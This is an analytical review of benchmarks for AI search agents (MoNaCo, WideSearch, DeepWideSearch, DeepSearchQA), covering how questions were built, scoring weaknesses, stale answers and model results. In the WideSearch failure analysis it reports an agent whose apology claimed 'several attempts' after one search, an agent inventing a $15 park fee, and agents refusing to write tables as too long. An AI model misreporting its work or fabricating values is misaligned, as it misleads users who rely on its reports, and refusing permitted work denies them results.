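Wolfson and colleagues accept that a question such as one about vegan dishes in Chile sounds ambiguous, but they argue that it has a definite answer if English Wikipedia is the only source. They cite the high overlap between workers' lists as support. The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because they kept asking workers until two lists agreed, so every accepted list would show high overlap even if most first attempts had failed to match. The share of list questions on which the first two workers agreed would be better evidence, but the paper does not report it. Limiting the source to Wikipedia also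 doesn't help a search agent that finds a genuine Chilean vegan dish on another website.

QAMPARI has the same weakness. Its paper acknowledges that the reference lists may omit correct answers, and describes an extended set of answers that partly solves the problem. A similar extension of MoNaCo could start with the answers that several models give but the reference list lacks.

A good answer can also lose points through the model judge's mistakes. Turali, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *PANINI-DR*, tested search agents on all 1,315 questions and found that the judge could wrongly lower a score when matching items. They had it grade each answer three times and kept the highest F1. This reduces random matching mistakes but can't restore an item missing from the reference list.

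### Do the questions look natural?

A natural question is one that a person would ask in order to learn the answer. To measure this, Wolfson and colleagues recruited 18 graduate students in natural language processing and data management, none of them authors of the paper. The students judged 900 questions, 100 from MoNaCo and 100 from each of the eight older benchmarks, without being told where each question came from. They recorded two things:

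- whether the most likely writer was an expert, an ordinary user or a rule-based program;
- how likely it was, on a scale from 1 to 5, that the writer already knew the answer.

The second measure is useful because a question can be grammatical and still seem pointless to anyone who doesn't know the answer. An older benchmark, for example, includes the question "Who is the sibling of the producer of Embedded in Baghdad?" BrowseComp uses such questions deliberately, and its writers know the answer and try to make it hard to find.

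The students thought a program had written 20% of the MoNaCo questions, an expert 49% and ordinary users 31%. For Natural Questions, the shares were 7%, 13% and 80%. On both measures together, MoNaCo was much closer to the four benchmarks that Wolfson and colleagues classed as natural than to the four they classed as artificial.

This is reasonable evidence that most of the questions don't look machine-made. But eighteen students with 50 questions each make exactly 900 judgments, so each question had only one judge and we can't tell how often two students would have agreed. With 100 questions per benchmark, the 95% confidence interval for MoNaCo's 20% runs from about 13% to 29%. The students, who study natural language processing, may also have recognised the style of well-known benchmarks such as HotpotQA.

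The study measured how the questions looked, not whether anyone would ask them. The people who typed the queries in Natural Questions presumably wanted to know the answers, whereas MoNaCo's writers were paid to imagine what somebody else might want to know, and were shown examples that encouraged them to write questions that take a lot of work to answer. The high share of questions attributed to experts fits the personas, many of whom were scholars. It also means MoNaCo is a better guide to research questions than to everyday searches.

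### No human score for whole questions

Nobody has measured how well people do on complete MoNaCo questions, so there is no human score to compare with the top score of 61.2% on the *MoNaCo Leaderboard*. A careful person might score well below 100%, because the reference lists are incomplete and some questions have more than one reasonable plan.

Wolfson and colleagues reply that testing people on the questions would take too long to be practical, and that they put their effort into validating the answers instead. If each lookup took 80 seconds, the average time for a Natural Questions annotation, a MoNaCo question with the median number of lookups would take half an hour and one with the mean number an hour and a half. The example about European parties, with 1,396 lookups, would take 31 hours. But a test on 50 questions of moderate size would be feasible and would give a rough idea of the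 highest score we should expect.

They also argue that running the operations as code leaves no room for human calculation errors. This does prevent arithmetic slips, but a plan can still contain the wrong operation, and code can have bugs. The published table of operators pairs the template for "is less than" with a function named "greater than", and vice versa, though that may be only a misprint.

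### Answers that go out of date

The authors labelled each question by how often they expected its answer to change:

| Expected change | Share of questions | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 655 |
| Every few years | 34.1% | 448 |
| Every year | 16.1% | 212 |

The question about the youngest NBA team specifies the year 2021, so its answer is fixed. The question about European parties depends on who their current leaders are, so its answer could change after a few leadership contests. A search agent that reads up-to-date pages may then lose points for a correct answer, while a model that relies on older, memorized facts gets full credit.

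The workers' answers are at least 16 months old by December 2026. If all the answers expected to change yearly and a third of those expected to change more slowly have changed since the workers wrote them, more than a quarter of the reference answers are now out of date. This is a rough guess, since the labels are predictions.

Wolfson and colleagues did not measure how much this affects scores, but they published the labels and the date of every answer so that researchers can allow for it. This goes further than older benchmarks such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) criticises for assuming that answers never change. The simplest solution is to report results separately for the 655 stable questions. Researchers can also ask for the answer as of the date the workers recorded it, but a search agent would then need to find old versions of pages.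 Turali and colleagues gave their agents a fixed collection of documents, which solves the problem only if the documents date from about the same time as the reference answers.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran avoid much of this in ListQA by requiring explicit dates in questions wherever they apply. They also limit each list to ten items, which makes the answers easier to check but excludes lists as long as MoNaCo's longest.

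### Using the questions for training

The project's web page suggests using MoNaCo both to evaluate models and to train research agents on its step-by-step solutions. The solutions contain the reference answers and the pages that support them, so a developer who trains a model on them can no longer test it fairly on the same questions. Developers who only want to test their models will also need to keep the published solutions out of their training data and their agents' search results.

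## MoNaCo: what models got wrong

When they released MoNaCo, Wolfson and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 on it. They asked 15 models to answer the questions from memory, tested two models on the lists that the questions depend on, and gave two models documents to read. The best F1 score on whole questions was 61.2%, from a model that had seen no documents.

### Answers from memory

In the closed-book test, all 15 models received the same instructions. They had to reply with a short list of names, numbers or dates, and they always had to answer, even if their information might be out of date. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then judged each reply against the reference answer. These eight results cover the whole range of scores:

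| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 68.1% | 59.5% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5 | 66.4% | 59.0% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 62.3% | 53.5% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.5% | 51.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 57.4% | 47.0% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 55.0% | 46.3% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 49.6% | 41.0% | 42.6% |

o3 got a perfect score on 38.7% of the questions, so its average on the others was about 37%. Some of that partial credit went to answers that most people would call wrong. If the answer is a number, the score is 1 − |a − b| / max(|a|, |b|), where a is the reference and b is the model's number. A model that answers 45% when the reference is 60% scores 0.75, and one that should count ten items but finds eight scores 0.80.

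Yes/no questions can also inflate scores, because a guess is right about half the time. The question about women leading European parties draws on hundreds of pages but has only two possible answers, so a correct "yes" doesn't show that the model knew who leads the parties.

The instruction to always answer also complicates the paper's conclusion that models hallucinate (produce false or unsupported statements). Models would presumably have declined to give some of their false answers if the prompt had allowed it.

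Recall was below precision for every model. For o3 the gap averaged 8.6 points across all questions. Turali and colleagues count 720 of the 1,315 questions as having a single answer, where precision and recall should be equal, and 595 as having a list. If the whole gap comes from the list questions, o3's recall on them was about 19 points below its precision.

The ranking partly reflects the models' settings. Claude 4 Opus had a budget of 6,000 tokens (short pieces of text) for its reasoning, while GPT-5 ran at its default, medium effort. 6,000 tokens is ample for the median question, which has 53 intermediate answers, but not for one with a thousand.

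The models that don't reason at length by default scored higher when their prompts included detailed worked solutions. Wolfson and colleagues gave them 21 solved examples with every intermediate question and answer. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 49.0% to 55.1%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 49.5% to 55.0%, level with Claude 4 Opus. Telling models to think step by step did not help, and neither did examples with only a short explanation. The 21 solved examples covered other questions, so GPT-4o must already have learned some of the facts it had failed to use.

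### Larger questions

Wolfson and colleagues also grouped the questions by the number of Wikipedia pages each one needed, and separately by the number of intermediate answers. Every model's F1 tended to fall as either number rose. o3 and GPT-5 scored about the same as the other models on questions that needed few pages, but well above them on questions that needed more than 20.

This pattern fits the earlier formula for how errors add up. It also means the models differ more on broad questions than the headline score shows.

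Some of the decline may come from errors in the benchmark, because a question with more pages also has more lookups whose reference answers could be wrong. Partial credit for numbers works in the opposite direction, since a percentage calculated from hundreds of facts can come out nearly right despite many mistakes, especially if they cancel out.

### Long lists

The clearest evidence about the kind of mistake models make comes from the 8,549 lookups whose answer is a list, such as the political parties of one country. Wolfson and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Llama 3-70B for the complete lists, again from memory. To save money, they matched items by shared words instead of with a model judge, so correct items worded differently could lose credit.

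| Items in the reference list | Number of lists | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall | Llama 3-70B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | 4,812 | 68.9% | 61.1% | 53.9% |
| 6–10 | 1,312 | 72.8% | 65.6% | 59.8% |
| 11–20 | 1,064 | 73.1% | 61.7% | 53.8% |
| 21–100 | 1,206 | 80.1% | 53.5% | 47.6% |
| 101–500 | 137 | 79.8% | 27.6% | 28.2% |
| Over 500 | 18 | 80.8% | 2.5% | 19.0% |

GPT-4o's precision rises to about 80% on long lists, but its recall falls sharply. The figures below convert these percentages into numbers of items to make the difference easier to see. They are approximate because they apply the average precision and recall to lists of a particular length.

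| Length of reference list | Correct items given | Wrong items given | Correct items left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 27 | 7 | 23 |
| 200 | 55 | 14 | 145 |
| 600 | 15 | 4 | 585 |

When the reference list has four items, GPT-4o adds wrong items almost as often as it omits correct ones, but when the list has 200, it omits about ten correct items for every wrong one it adds. Some of the "wrong" items may be correct answers missing from the reference list, which would make the imbalance larger.

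High precision on long lists doesn't necessarily mean the model is more careful with them. A plausible guess is more likely to be right when there are 300 correct answers than when there are three. A model that gives only part of a long list can also include only the best-known items, which it is least likely to get wrong.

Lack of knowledge does not fully explain low recall either. On the 18 longest lists, Llama 3-70B, generally the weaker model on these lists, found 19.0% of the items and GPT-4o found 2.5%. Eighteen lists are too few for a firm comparison, but GPT-4o probably knew more than 15 of the 600 items and may have stopped writing early. The solved examples printed in the paper include lists of 8 and 27 items, which may have influenced the length of its answers.

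Omissions are harder for readers to detect than inventions, because readers can look up a suspicious item but not a missing one. A short final answer can also hide omissions. Finding the youngest of the 30 NBA teams requires considering all 30. A model that considers only 20 of them, chosen at random, has a one in three chance of missing the right one, yet it would still answer with a single, plausible team name.

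### What happened when models got documents

Wolfson and colleagues gave models documents in two ways to see whether this would make up for gaps in their memory. For ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, they split Wikipedia into 80 million paragraphs, tables and lists, and used BM25 to choose 20 for each question. BM25 is a standard keyword search method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. For oracle retrieval, they supplied all the evidence that the workers had recorded.

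| What the model had | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall | GPT-4o F1 | Llama 3.1-405B F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the question | 57.4% | 47.0% | 49.0% | 47.7% |
| 20 documents chosen by BM25 | 48.2% | 34.9% | 37.3% | 35.1% |
| All the recorded evidence | 67.3% | 56.1% | 58.7% | 58.8% |

The 20 documents lowered GPT-4o's F1 by almost 12 points, even though the prompt allowed it to ignore irrelevant ones. A model that ignored every irrelevant document would have lost nothing. The gap between the first two rows therefore measures the harm done by poor retrieval minus any help from the good documents.

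One keyword search retrieves poor documents for these questions. For example, the question about European parties names no party, so its words don't match the pages that identify each party's leader. Even a perfect search could not fit the evidence for the largest questions into 20 paragraphs and tables.

GPT-4o's recall fell by 12 points and its precision by 9. It may have answered from the incomplete set of items it was given and stopped using its memory, but the experiment doesn't test this directly. Keyword search slightly raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on FRAMES, so it isn't always harmful.

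GPT-4o scored 21 points higher with the oracle than with BM25, which is how much it could gain from better retrieval without any change to the model. The oracle helps both by supplying missing evidence and by removing distracting documents. GPT-4o scored only 10 points higher with the oracle than with no documents, so complete evidence added less to its memory than we might expect. The solved examples in the closed-book test added about 60% as much as the evidence did. Wolfson and colleagues didn't report a run that combined the examples with the evidence, which might have done better than either alone.

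The remaining 41 points are the hardest to interpret. The model had the evidence, so failed search can't explain them. It may have overlooked facts in a very long input (one question has 2,379 paragraphs and tables of evidence), combined them incorrectly or miscalculated. It may also have given good answers that the benchmark marked wrong because a reference list was incomplete or another plan was just as reasonable. The judge could have made mistakes too.

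To separate these causes, we would need to know how well a careful person would do with the same documents and scoring. GPT-4o's 58.7% would be 26 points behind people if they scored 85%, but only 11 points behind if they scored 70%, in which case most of the missing 41 points would come from the benchmark. Nobody has measured this, so we can't tell how much of the problem is GPT-4o's reasoning.

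As on FRAMES, the oracle score is no ceiling for other models. o3 did better from memory than GPT-4o did with all the evidence.

### Giving GPT-5 a search tool

The original experiments did not include search agents. *Pix2Evidence* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later gave GPT-5 a tool that searches screenshots of Wikipedia pages and transcriptions of their text. The model could search up to 15 times per question and received three results per search. On all 1,315 questions, its F1 scores with six versions of the tool ranged from 46.7% to 48.2%, lower than the 60.1% GPT-5 had scored without any documents in the original test.

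It is tempting to conclude that searching cost GPT-5 12 points or more, much as BM25 had harmed GPT-4o. The two tests differ in too many ways for that:

- **Judge.** The original test used GPT-4.1. Liu and colleagues used a model judge too, but they don't name it for this experiment.
- **Prompt.** The original instructions made the model answer from memory even if it was unsure. The search agent had a different prompt, and a change of prompt can matter a lot. When Turali and colleagues gave one model the same saved documents twice, it scored 60.1% when told that they contained the answer, and 54.7% when told that they might not and that it could decline.
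- **Search budget.** Fifteen searches with three results each provide at most 45 screenshots, and a Wikipedia page takes about four on average. This is enough for many of the smaller questions but not for those that need hundreds of pages.

The agent also seems to have used little of its budget. In the runs with complete records, GPT-5 read 9.3 to 9.8 million tokens in total, or about 7,000 per question. If a screenshot takes roughly 900 tokens, the agent read about eight screenshots per question, which is the output of fewer than three searches. The true number is probably lower, because an agent of this kind normally rereads its earlier results at each step.

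Outdated reference answers probably explain little of the gap, because the screenshots came from a copy of Wikipedia made in August 2025, the month of MoNaCo's release. A closed-book run of GPT-5 with the same judge and a matching prompt is still missing. It should be affordable, since each complete GPT-5 run with search cost about $57.

The six search tools are also hard to rank because their scores span only 1.4 points. When Turali and colleagues compared pairs of research systems on the same questions, the 95% confidence intervals extended about two points on either side of the measured difference.

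The screenshots came from an earlier project. *PIXELRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2026) ran a GPT-5 agent on all of MoNaCo, with up to 20 searches and five results per search. It compared its own screenshot search with extracted-text search, Google and the search service DS-Serve. Screenshot search had the highest F1 and cost a quarter to half as much as the alternatives.

Their main comparison plots scores against cost, so the ordering is safer to use than any value read off the plot. They also describe the measure as token-level F1, which normally means word overlap, and call it MoNaCo's official metric. But the official metric has a judge match whole items, so it is unclear whether their scores are comparable with the leaderboard's.

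Here too, the agent apparently searched very little. With screenshots, it read 3.6 million tokens over the whole benchmark, or about 2,700 per question, which is fewer than one set of five screenshots normally takes. If that total includes the images, GPT-5 must have answered many questions from memory without searching. With extracted text, it read about ten times as many tokens and scored lower.

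### Full research systems

There seems to be no published MoNaCo result for a frontier model released in 2026. The highest entries on the *MoNaCo Leaderboard* are all closed-book runs of models from 2025. Newer models would probably score higher, but someone would have to run them to find out by how much.

There are published results for full research systems, although the model behind them is also from 2025. In October 2026, Turali and colleagues tested eight systems that plan an investigation, run searches and keep track of what they find. All eight used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and the same fixed collection of documents. For three of the systems, another model then removed every claim that it found no support for in the system's saved documents. The last column gives the scores after this step.

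| System | F1, all questions | Precision, lists | Recall, lists | F1, supported claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyMem | 61.2% | 65.4% | 56.6% | 35.2% |
| Open Deep Search | 57.1% | 65.2% | 51.9% | – |
| IterResearch | 56.4% | 61.7% | 54.6% | – |
| SLEUTH | 55.6% | 67.8% | 50.3% | 41.7% |
| PANINI-DR | 54.9% | 69.0% | 46.2% | 44.3% |
| Re-TRAC | 54.4% | 59.1% | 50.7% | – |
| PyRAG | 44.6% | 58.1% | 38.0% | – |
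| Omni-Decision | 35.9% | 39.9% | 28.1% | – |

HyMem's 61.2% equals o3's closed-book score, but the two are not directly comparable because Turali and colleagues used a newer judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, and kept the best of its three gradings, which can only raise a score. They did not report a closed-book score for gpt-oss-120b, so it is also unclear how much searching added.

The last column suggests that memory contributed a lot. HyMem answered 139 of the questions without retrieving anything, and its F1 falls by 26 points when only supported claims count. The F1 of PANINI-DR, Turali and colleagues' system, falls by less than 11 points, which puts it ahead. However, this check is too strict for MoNaCo because it looks for support within one stretch of 80,000 characters at a time, so it can reject a correct total or average whose inputs are spread over more text.

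All eight systems had higher precision than recall on lists, so they still tended to omit items even when they searched. One reason is that they didn't find enough of the pages. PANINI-DR's searches found 95% of the recorded evidence pages on FRAMES, where a question needs at most 15 articles, but only 52% on MoNaCo. SLEUTH's figures were 82% and 37%. Some of the missing pages may have been unnecessary because another page gave the same fact, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

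Turali and colleagues also gave gpt-oss-120b the recorded evidence pages directly, and it scored 55.0%. This did not fully repeat the original oracle test, because the model saw only roughly half of the evidence. About 28% of the listed sources could not be matched to a page, and the model read only 72% of the text of the others, in the form of short notes. HyMem and three other systems scored higher with their own searches, so 55.0% is not an upper limit.

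PANINI-DR's design probably helps explain why it had the highest precision but fairly low recall. A separate model checks each finding against its source before the system can build on it. Removing these checks on a sample of 200 MoNaCo questions lowered F1 from 58.3% to 51.7%, though the checks increased the median amount of text read per question about sixfold. But the system checks a list as a whole, and the checking model can approve a list even when it notes that items are missing. If a later search produces a new list, the system replaces the old one instead of combining the two.

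## WideSearch: large tables in which every cell must be right

MoNaCo scores only the final answer to each question. In WideSearch, a benchmark ByteDance released in 2025, the model has to search the live web and fill in a table with all the requested facts. By the benchmark's main measure, one wrong, missing or extra cell makes the whole answer wrong.

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. One asks for every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, tour name, country, city and venue. The reference table has 533 rows, or 2,665 cells. No single cell is hard to find, but the question is difficult because there are so many to fill.

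The English tables average 939 cells and the Chinese ones 2,001. A few very large tables raise these averages, and 138 of the 200 tables have at most 1,000 cells.

### How ByteDance chose the questions

The selection had five steps:

1. Annotators picked suitable questions from real user queries and rewrote them to remove ambiguity.
2. An annotator searched the web for a complete answer and recorded the time, the search queries and the number of pages consulted.
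3. Several strong models tried to answer without tools. If any of them gave a complete and correct table, the team dropped the question.
4. The team dropped questions that the annotator had finished in under 10 minutes or with fewer than 10 pages.
5. A commercial search agent answered each remaining question, and both people and the scoring program graded its reply. If the grades were less than 95% similar, the team revised the question and its reference table.

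The third step removes a question only if a model can fill in the whole table correctly from memory, so a question stays in the benchmark even if a model can fill in 95% of its table this way.

To measure the effort involved, 30 people worked on 100 of the questions, with two people attempting each one separately. The more accurate attempt at each question took 2.33 hours and 44 web pages on average. MoNaCo's average is similar, at 43.3 pages, but it counts only pages that hold evidence for the answer, while the WideSearch figure includes pages people opened to double-check a fact.

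### Scoring by cell, row and table

A reply scores zero if the program can't read it as a table or if the columns are wrong. Otherwise, the program matches the reply's rows to the reference rows, using the date in the Taylor Swift example, and compares the cells by a separate rule for each column. For instance, the country must match exactly, while a model judge decides whether two venue descriptions refer to the same place.

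WideSearch has two main scores besides the strict success rate, which here is the share of perfect tables. Cell F1 is computed over individual cells. Row F1 counts a row as correct only if all its cells are right.

With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the program agreed with people 98.0% of the time on 200 replies, and three other judges did about as well. This is good evidence for the cell scores but weaker evidence for the strict success rate, because one wrongly rejected cell fails a perfect table. If the 2% of disagreements were spread evenly, a 500-cell table would have ten. The replies also came from commercial search agents, the kind of system the team had used to revise the questions in step 5, so agreement may be lower for other systems.

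### Results at launch

Wong and colleagues ran each system four times on every question. In the rows marked "several agents", a lead agent split up the question and gave the parts to other agents. The table shows some of the results:

| System | Perfect tables | Row F1 | Cell F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, several agents | 5.1% | 37.8% | 57.3% |
| OpenAI o3, one agent | 4.5% | 34.0% | 52.6% |
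| Gemini 2.5 Pro, commercial version with browsing | 4.3% | 36.6% | 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, several agents | 3.6% | 38.5% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, one agent | 0.4% | 20.7% | 41.3% |
| One person working alone | 20.0% | 69.2% | 82.4% |

The best strict result was 5.1%, or 41 perfect tables out of 800 attempts. Thirty of the 41 were in English, and the English tables are about half as large on average. Claude Sonnet 4 got more cells right than o3 but produced only 29 perfect tables.

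The human scores come from a separate, much smaller test in which ten people answered two questions each. They could take as long as they liked and use any tool, including AI assistants. Four of their 20 tables were perfect, a rate of 20% with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 44%. Wong and colleagues say that several people who check one another's work can reach nearly 100%. They made the reference tables this way, so the claim mostly describes how the benchmark defines a correct answer.

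### Testing whether errors are independent

The human errors must be clustered, not independent as the earlier formula for how errors add up assumes. If each cell independently had an 82.4% chance of being right, a person would complete a 100-cell table perfectly about once in 250 million attempts, and nearly all the tables in the benchmark are larger than that. People completed one table in five perfectly. Twenty tables is a small sample, but chance can't explain a gap of that size.

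Part of the explanation is that some tables are much easier than others. Wong and colleagues had one model, Kimi K2, attempt each question up to 128 times. Its success rate in the main test was 1.1%. If every attempt at every question had that chance of success, the model would have solved about 76% of the questions at least once in 128 attempts. It solved fewer than 20%, so its perfect tables came from the same few questions.

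Errors also tend to fall in the same rows of a table, as happens when someone leaves out a row and loses all its cells at once. *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) gives the median number of columns in WideSearch as six. With six columns and independent errors, people would get about 31% of rows entirely right, but their row F1 was 69.2%. Differences between tables could explain some of this gap, but if four of the 20 tables were perfect and the other 16 had 78% of their cells right, the expected share of correct rows would still be only 38%.

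One page can also fill many cells. People consulted 44 pages per question, and the tables average about 1,470 cells, or roughly 33 cells per page. If errors were independent between pages instead of between cells, a person who handled 96% of pages correctly would produce a perfect table about once in five attempts. That accuracy is plausible, but about 96% of the cells would then be right, instead of 82%, so we still need large differences between tables to explain the results.

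Jeong's Ko-WideSearch provides a second test with a much larger sample, 228 tables about Korean topics that AI agents compiled and checked. The tables are small, with a median of 14 to 21 rows depending on difficulty level. GPT-5.5 had a row F1 of 53.7%. If errors in different rows were independent, it would complete a 14-row table perfectly about 0.02% of the time, and an eight-row table, the smallest size, less than 1% of the time. It actually completed 44 of the 228 perfectly (19.3%).

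Longer tables weren't noticeably harder, either. Across models, row F1 was 35% for tables of 8 to 15 rows, 31% for 16 to 30 rows and 35% for longer ones. Jeong attributes this to the longest lists often being sports seasons, which are easy to go through systematically. The number of cells is therefore a poor choice for N in the formula. The number of separate steps that can go wrong, such as finding a page or choosing the right definition, would be better but is much harder to count.

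### What went wrong in the searches

The records of failed searches help explain the clustering. Wong and colleagues give four examples, all from Gemini 2.5 Pro working as a single agent.

In the first, the agent had to list the top five universities in each of five subject areas, along with their overall rankings, websites, application deadlines and fees. It searched for the subject rankings but never for the other details. An incomplete set of queries can cause errors in several columns at once.

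In the second case, the task was to find the annual economic growth of every country in sub-Saharan Africa from 2022 to 2024. The agent found a World Bank page with figures for the region as a whole. It could have searched for individual countries, but it gave up and returned no table, so it lost credit for every cell. In its apology, the agent mentioned "several attempts", although the published record shows only one search.

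The third example is a misuse of evidence. The agent was looking for the minimum grade average for a master's degree in civil engineering at Harvard, and reported 3.0 out of 4.0, a figure from the University of Houston's website. This mistake affects one cell, so it is closer to the independent errors that the formula assumes. It is also hard for a reader to spot, because 3.0 is a plausible requirement.

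In the last example, the agent found no entrance fee for Everglades National Park in June 2025 and made up a fee of $15. Other attempts failed for simpler reasons. Some agents sent badly formed requests to their search tools, exceeded their input limits, or refused to write a table because it would be too long.

Wong and colleagues don't say how common each type of failure was, but Jeong counted failures on the Korean tables. Claude Opus 4.7 had a substantially wrong set of rows in 18% of its tables. In another 66%, the rows were essentially right but at least one cell was wrong, and the remaining 16% were perfect. The smallest models got the rows wrong much more often. As models improve, more of their failures seem to resemble the Harvard example, in which the agent finds the right row and fills in the wrong value.

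### Whether one wrong cell should fail a table

Requiring every cell to be right makes sense when a single missing entry can do harm, as in a list of application deadlines. A table that is 98% correct may save its user less work than one would expect from the score, because nobody can tell which 2% is wrong without checking everything.

But strict success has serious weaknesses as a way to compare models. A blank reply and a table with one mistake in 5,000 cells both score zero. The reference tables must also be nearly perfect. If one reference cell in a thousand were wrong, with errors spread randomly, a 500-cell table would have a 39% chance of containing at least one error, and a model that got everything right would then fail. Some of the questions that Kimi K2 never solved may have such errors.

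Differences in wording can have the same effect. Jeong's scoring program uses fixed rules, so Jeong had a model judge recheck the names, places and other text that the program had rejected. The judge accepted 35% of GPT-5.5's rejected cells. Accepting such cells raised row F1 by only 0.8 to 4.9 points for the nine models in Jeong's comparison, but the effect on the share of perfect tables could be larger.

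Strict success also favours models that do well on a few short tables. Solar-Open-2-preview, a Korean model, completed 9.7% of Jeong's tables perfectly, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, although GPT-5.4-mini had a clearly higher row F1 (33.3% against 24.4%). Jeong considers perfect tables the most important outcome but ranks the models by row F1, which is sensible because graded scores separate models better when perfect tables are rare.

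### Dividing the work among several agents

Broad searches are easy to divide, because one agent can look up Harvard while another looks up Yale. In the launch tests, using several agents raised cell F1 by 3 to 7 points for all seven models. It had little effect on the share of tables that were entirely correct, which fell slightly for one model. The agents also did more work in total. Claude Sonnet 4 ran about 28 searches per question with several agents and 8 with one, so some of the gain may have come from searching more.

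*WIDESEEK-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison between two versions of the same small model, trained on the same data. One worked alone for up to 50 turns and reached a cell F1 of 28.1%. The other led up to ten agents at a time and reached 40.0%, about the same as DeepSeek-R1, a model nearly 170 times larger, working alone. Both versions almost never produced a perfect table.

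Xu and colleagues also found that giving a single untrained agent more turns soon stopped helping, because its context window filled up. Adding agents kept improving the trained system's performance up to the limit of ten. Without the training, performance fell at ten agents, probably because the lead agent couldn't reconcile their conflicting reports.

The way a system divides the work matters too. In *A-MapReduce*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that first lists the rows it needs to fill, then writes a standard instruction for looking up each row and decides how to group the rows. One task asked for the ten richest people on the Forbes list in each of six years, which makes 60 rows. At first, the system assigned a separate agent to every row. When it could use hints saved from earlier tasks, it assigned one agent to each year, so that ten rows could share the same sources:

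| | One agent per row | One agent per year |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 60 | 6 |
| Time | 39 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Cost | $1.56 | $1.20 |
| Cell F1 | 76% | 79% |

This is only one task, but it fits the evidence that a page is a more natural unit of work than a cell. Across all of WideSearch, the system using GPT-5-mini reached a cell F1 of 67.8% with the saved hints and 64.6% without them. Two other agent systems using the same model scored 51.3% and 55.0%.

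Running more agents at once does not guarantee a faster answer. *Kimi K2.5*, a 2026 report on a later Kimi model, reports waiting times up to 4.5 times shorter on broad searches. But in *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran more agents at once than any other model tested, and its speed-up from doing so was no greater than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Agents may repeat one another's work or wait for the slowest one to finish.

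### DeepWideSearch: finding the subject first

Most WideSearch questions directly specify the table's subject. *DeepWideSearch* (Lan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) contains 220 questions in which the model must first work out the subject. Of these, 85 take a puzzle from BrowseComp or a similar benchmark and ask for a table about its answer. One describes a champion athlete, the badminton player Lin Dan, without naming him, and asks for a table of the matches he played from 2010 to 2020. The other 135 are WideSearch questions in which a riddle replaces a name.

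The best system was WebSailor, a search agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4. It completed 2.4% of the tables perfectly and had a cell F1 of 32.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32.1% without any tools, higher than every other agent. Searching helped models identify the subject. GPT-5 named it correctly 58% of the time without tools and 74% of the time with WebSailor. But agents often failed to turn this into a better table. Some identified the subject and then filled in the table from memory, and in about a quarter of cases the agent ran out of space in its context window.

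The questions made from puzzles were much harder than those made from WideSearch. Averaged over models and agents, the subject was right 33% of the time on the puzzle questions and cell F1 was 9%, compared with 89% and 35% on the WideSearch questions. Choosing the wrong subject can make every cell wrong, which is the most extreme form of clustered errors.

The second group also shows that models can fill in part of WideSearch's tables from memory. Without tools, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average cell F1 of 38% on these questions, even though the riddles should have made them harder. Evidently, removing the questions that a model could answer perfectly had left many that it could answer in part.

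Lan and colleagues report that WideSearch tables average 451 cells, less than a third of the average in the original paper. The reason for the difference is unclear. With the smaller average, a page would correspond to about 10 cells instead of 33, but independent errors would still make perfect tables practically impossible.

### The best scores of 2026

Cell scores have risen considerably since the launch. These are some of the highest results published in the first seven months of 2026, with the human scores for comparison:

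| System | Cell F1 | Row F1 | Perfect tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchOS with GLM-5, best of three runs | 80.3% | 56.5% | – |
| Kimi K2.5, several agents | 79.0% | – | – |
| A-MapReduce with GPT-5-mini, average of four runs | 67.8% | 45.2% | 7.5% |
| One person working alone | 82.4% | 69.2% | 20.0% |

According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the same model scored 72.8% with a single agent. SearchOS, which Zhang, Gao and colleagues describe in *SearchOS-V1* (2026), gives its agents a shared record of empty cells and failed searches. A plain single agent using GLM-5, the model SearchOS used, scored 72.9%. SearchOS improved on this mostly by finding more of the cells. Recall rose from 70% to 80%, and precision rose by only one point.

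The SearchOS score is inflated because it is the best of three attempts at each question. When WideSearch launched, taking the best of four attempts raised the cell F1 of a multi-agent Claude Sonnet 4 system from 62% to 73%. Even so, SearchOS scores well below people on whole rows, although its cell F1 is close to theirs. Its mistakes are apparently spread over more rows, so a user would have more rows to correct.

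The 7.5% strict rate comes from a small model released in 2025, so stronger models can probably do better. Zhang and colleagues report no strict rate for WideSearch, and many newer papers focus on cell F1. Some also use only part of the benchmark. *FALCA* (2026), for example, uses only the English questions. At launch, o3 with several agents scored 64% on those questions and 50% on the Chinese ones.

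Results for the same system can also differ between papers. *Web2BigTable* (2026) reports the best performance on WideSearch at the time and attributes most of its advantage to learned ways of splitting up tasks. When Zhang and colleagues ran that system with GLM-5, it scored 73.8%, less than a point above the plain single agent.

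## DeepSearchQA: complete lists and knowing when to stop

A WideSearch question specifies the columns of a table and usually its subject. A prompt in DeepSearchQA, which Google launched in December 2025, instead gives a set of conditions, and the agent has to find everything that meets them. Most prompts don't specify how many items there are, so the agent has to decide when its list is complete.

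Gupta and colleagues described the benchmark in a paper the following month. Expert annotators wrote its 900 prompts by hand, covering 17 fields, including health, finance and history. About 65% of the reference answers are sets of items, and the rest are single names or values. To keep the answers from changing, the prompts specify dates or rely on sources that should stay the same, such as the 2020 census.

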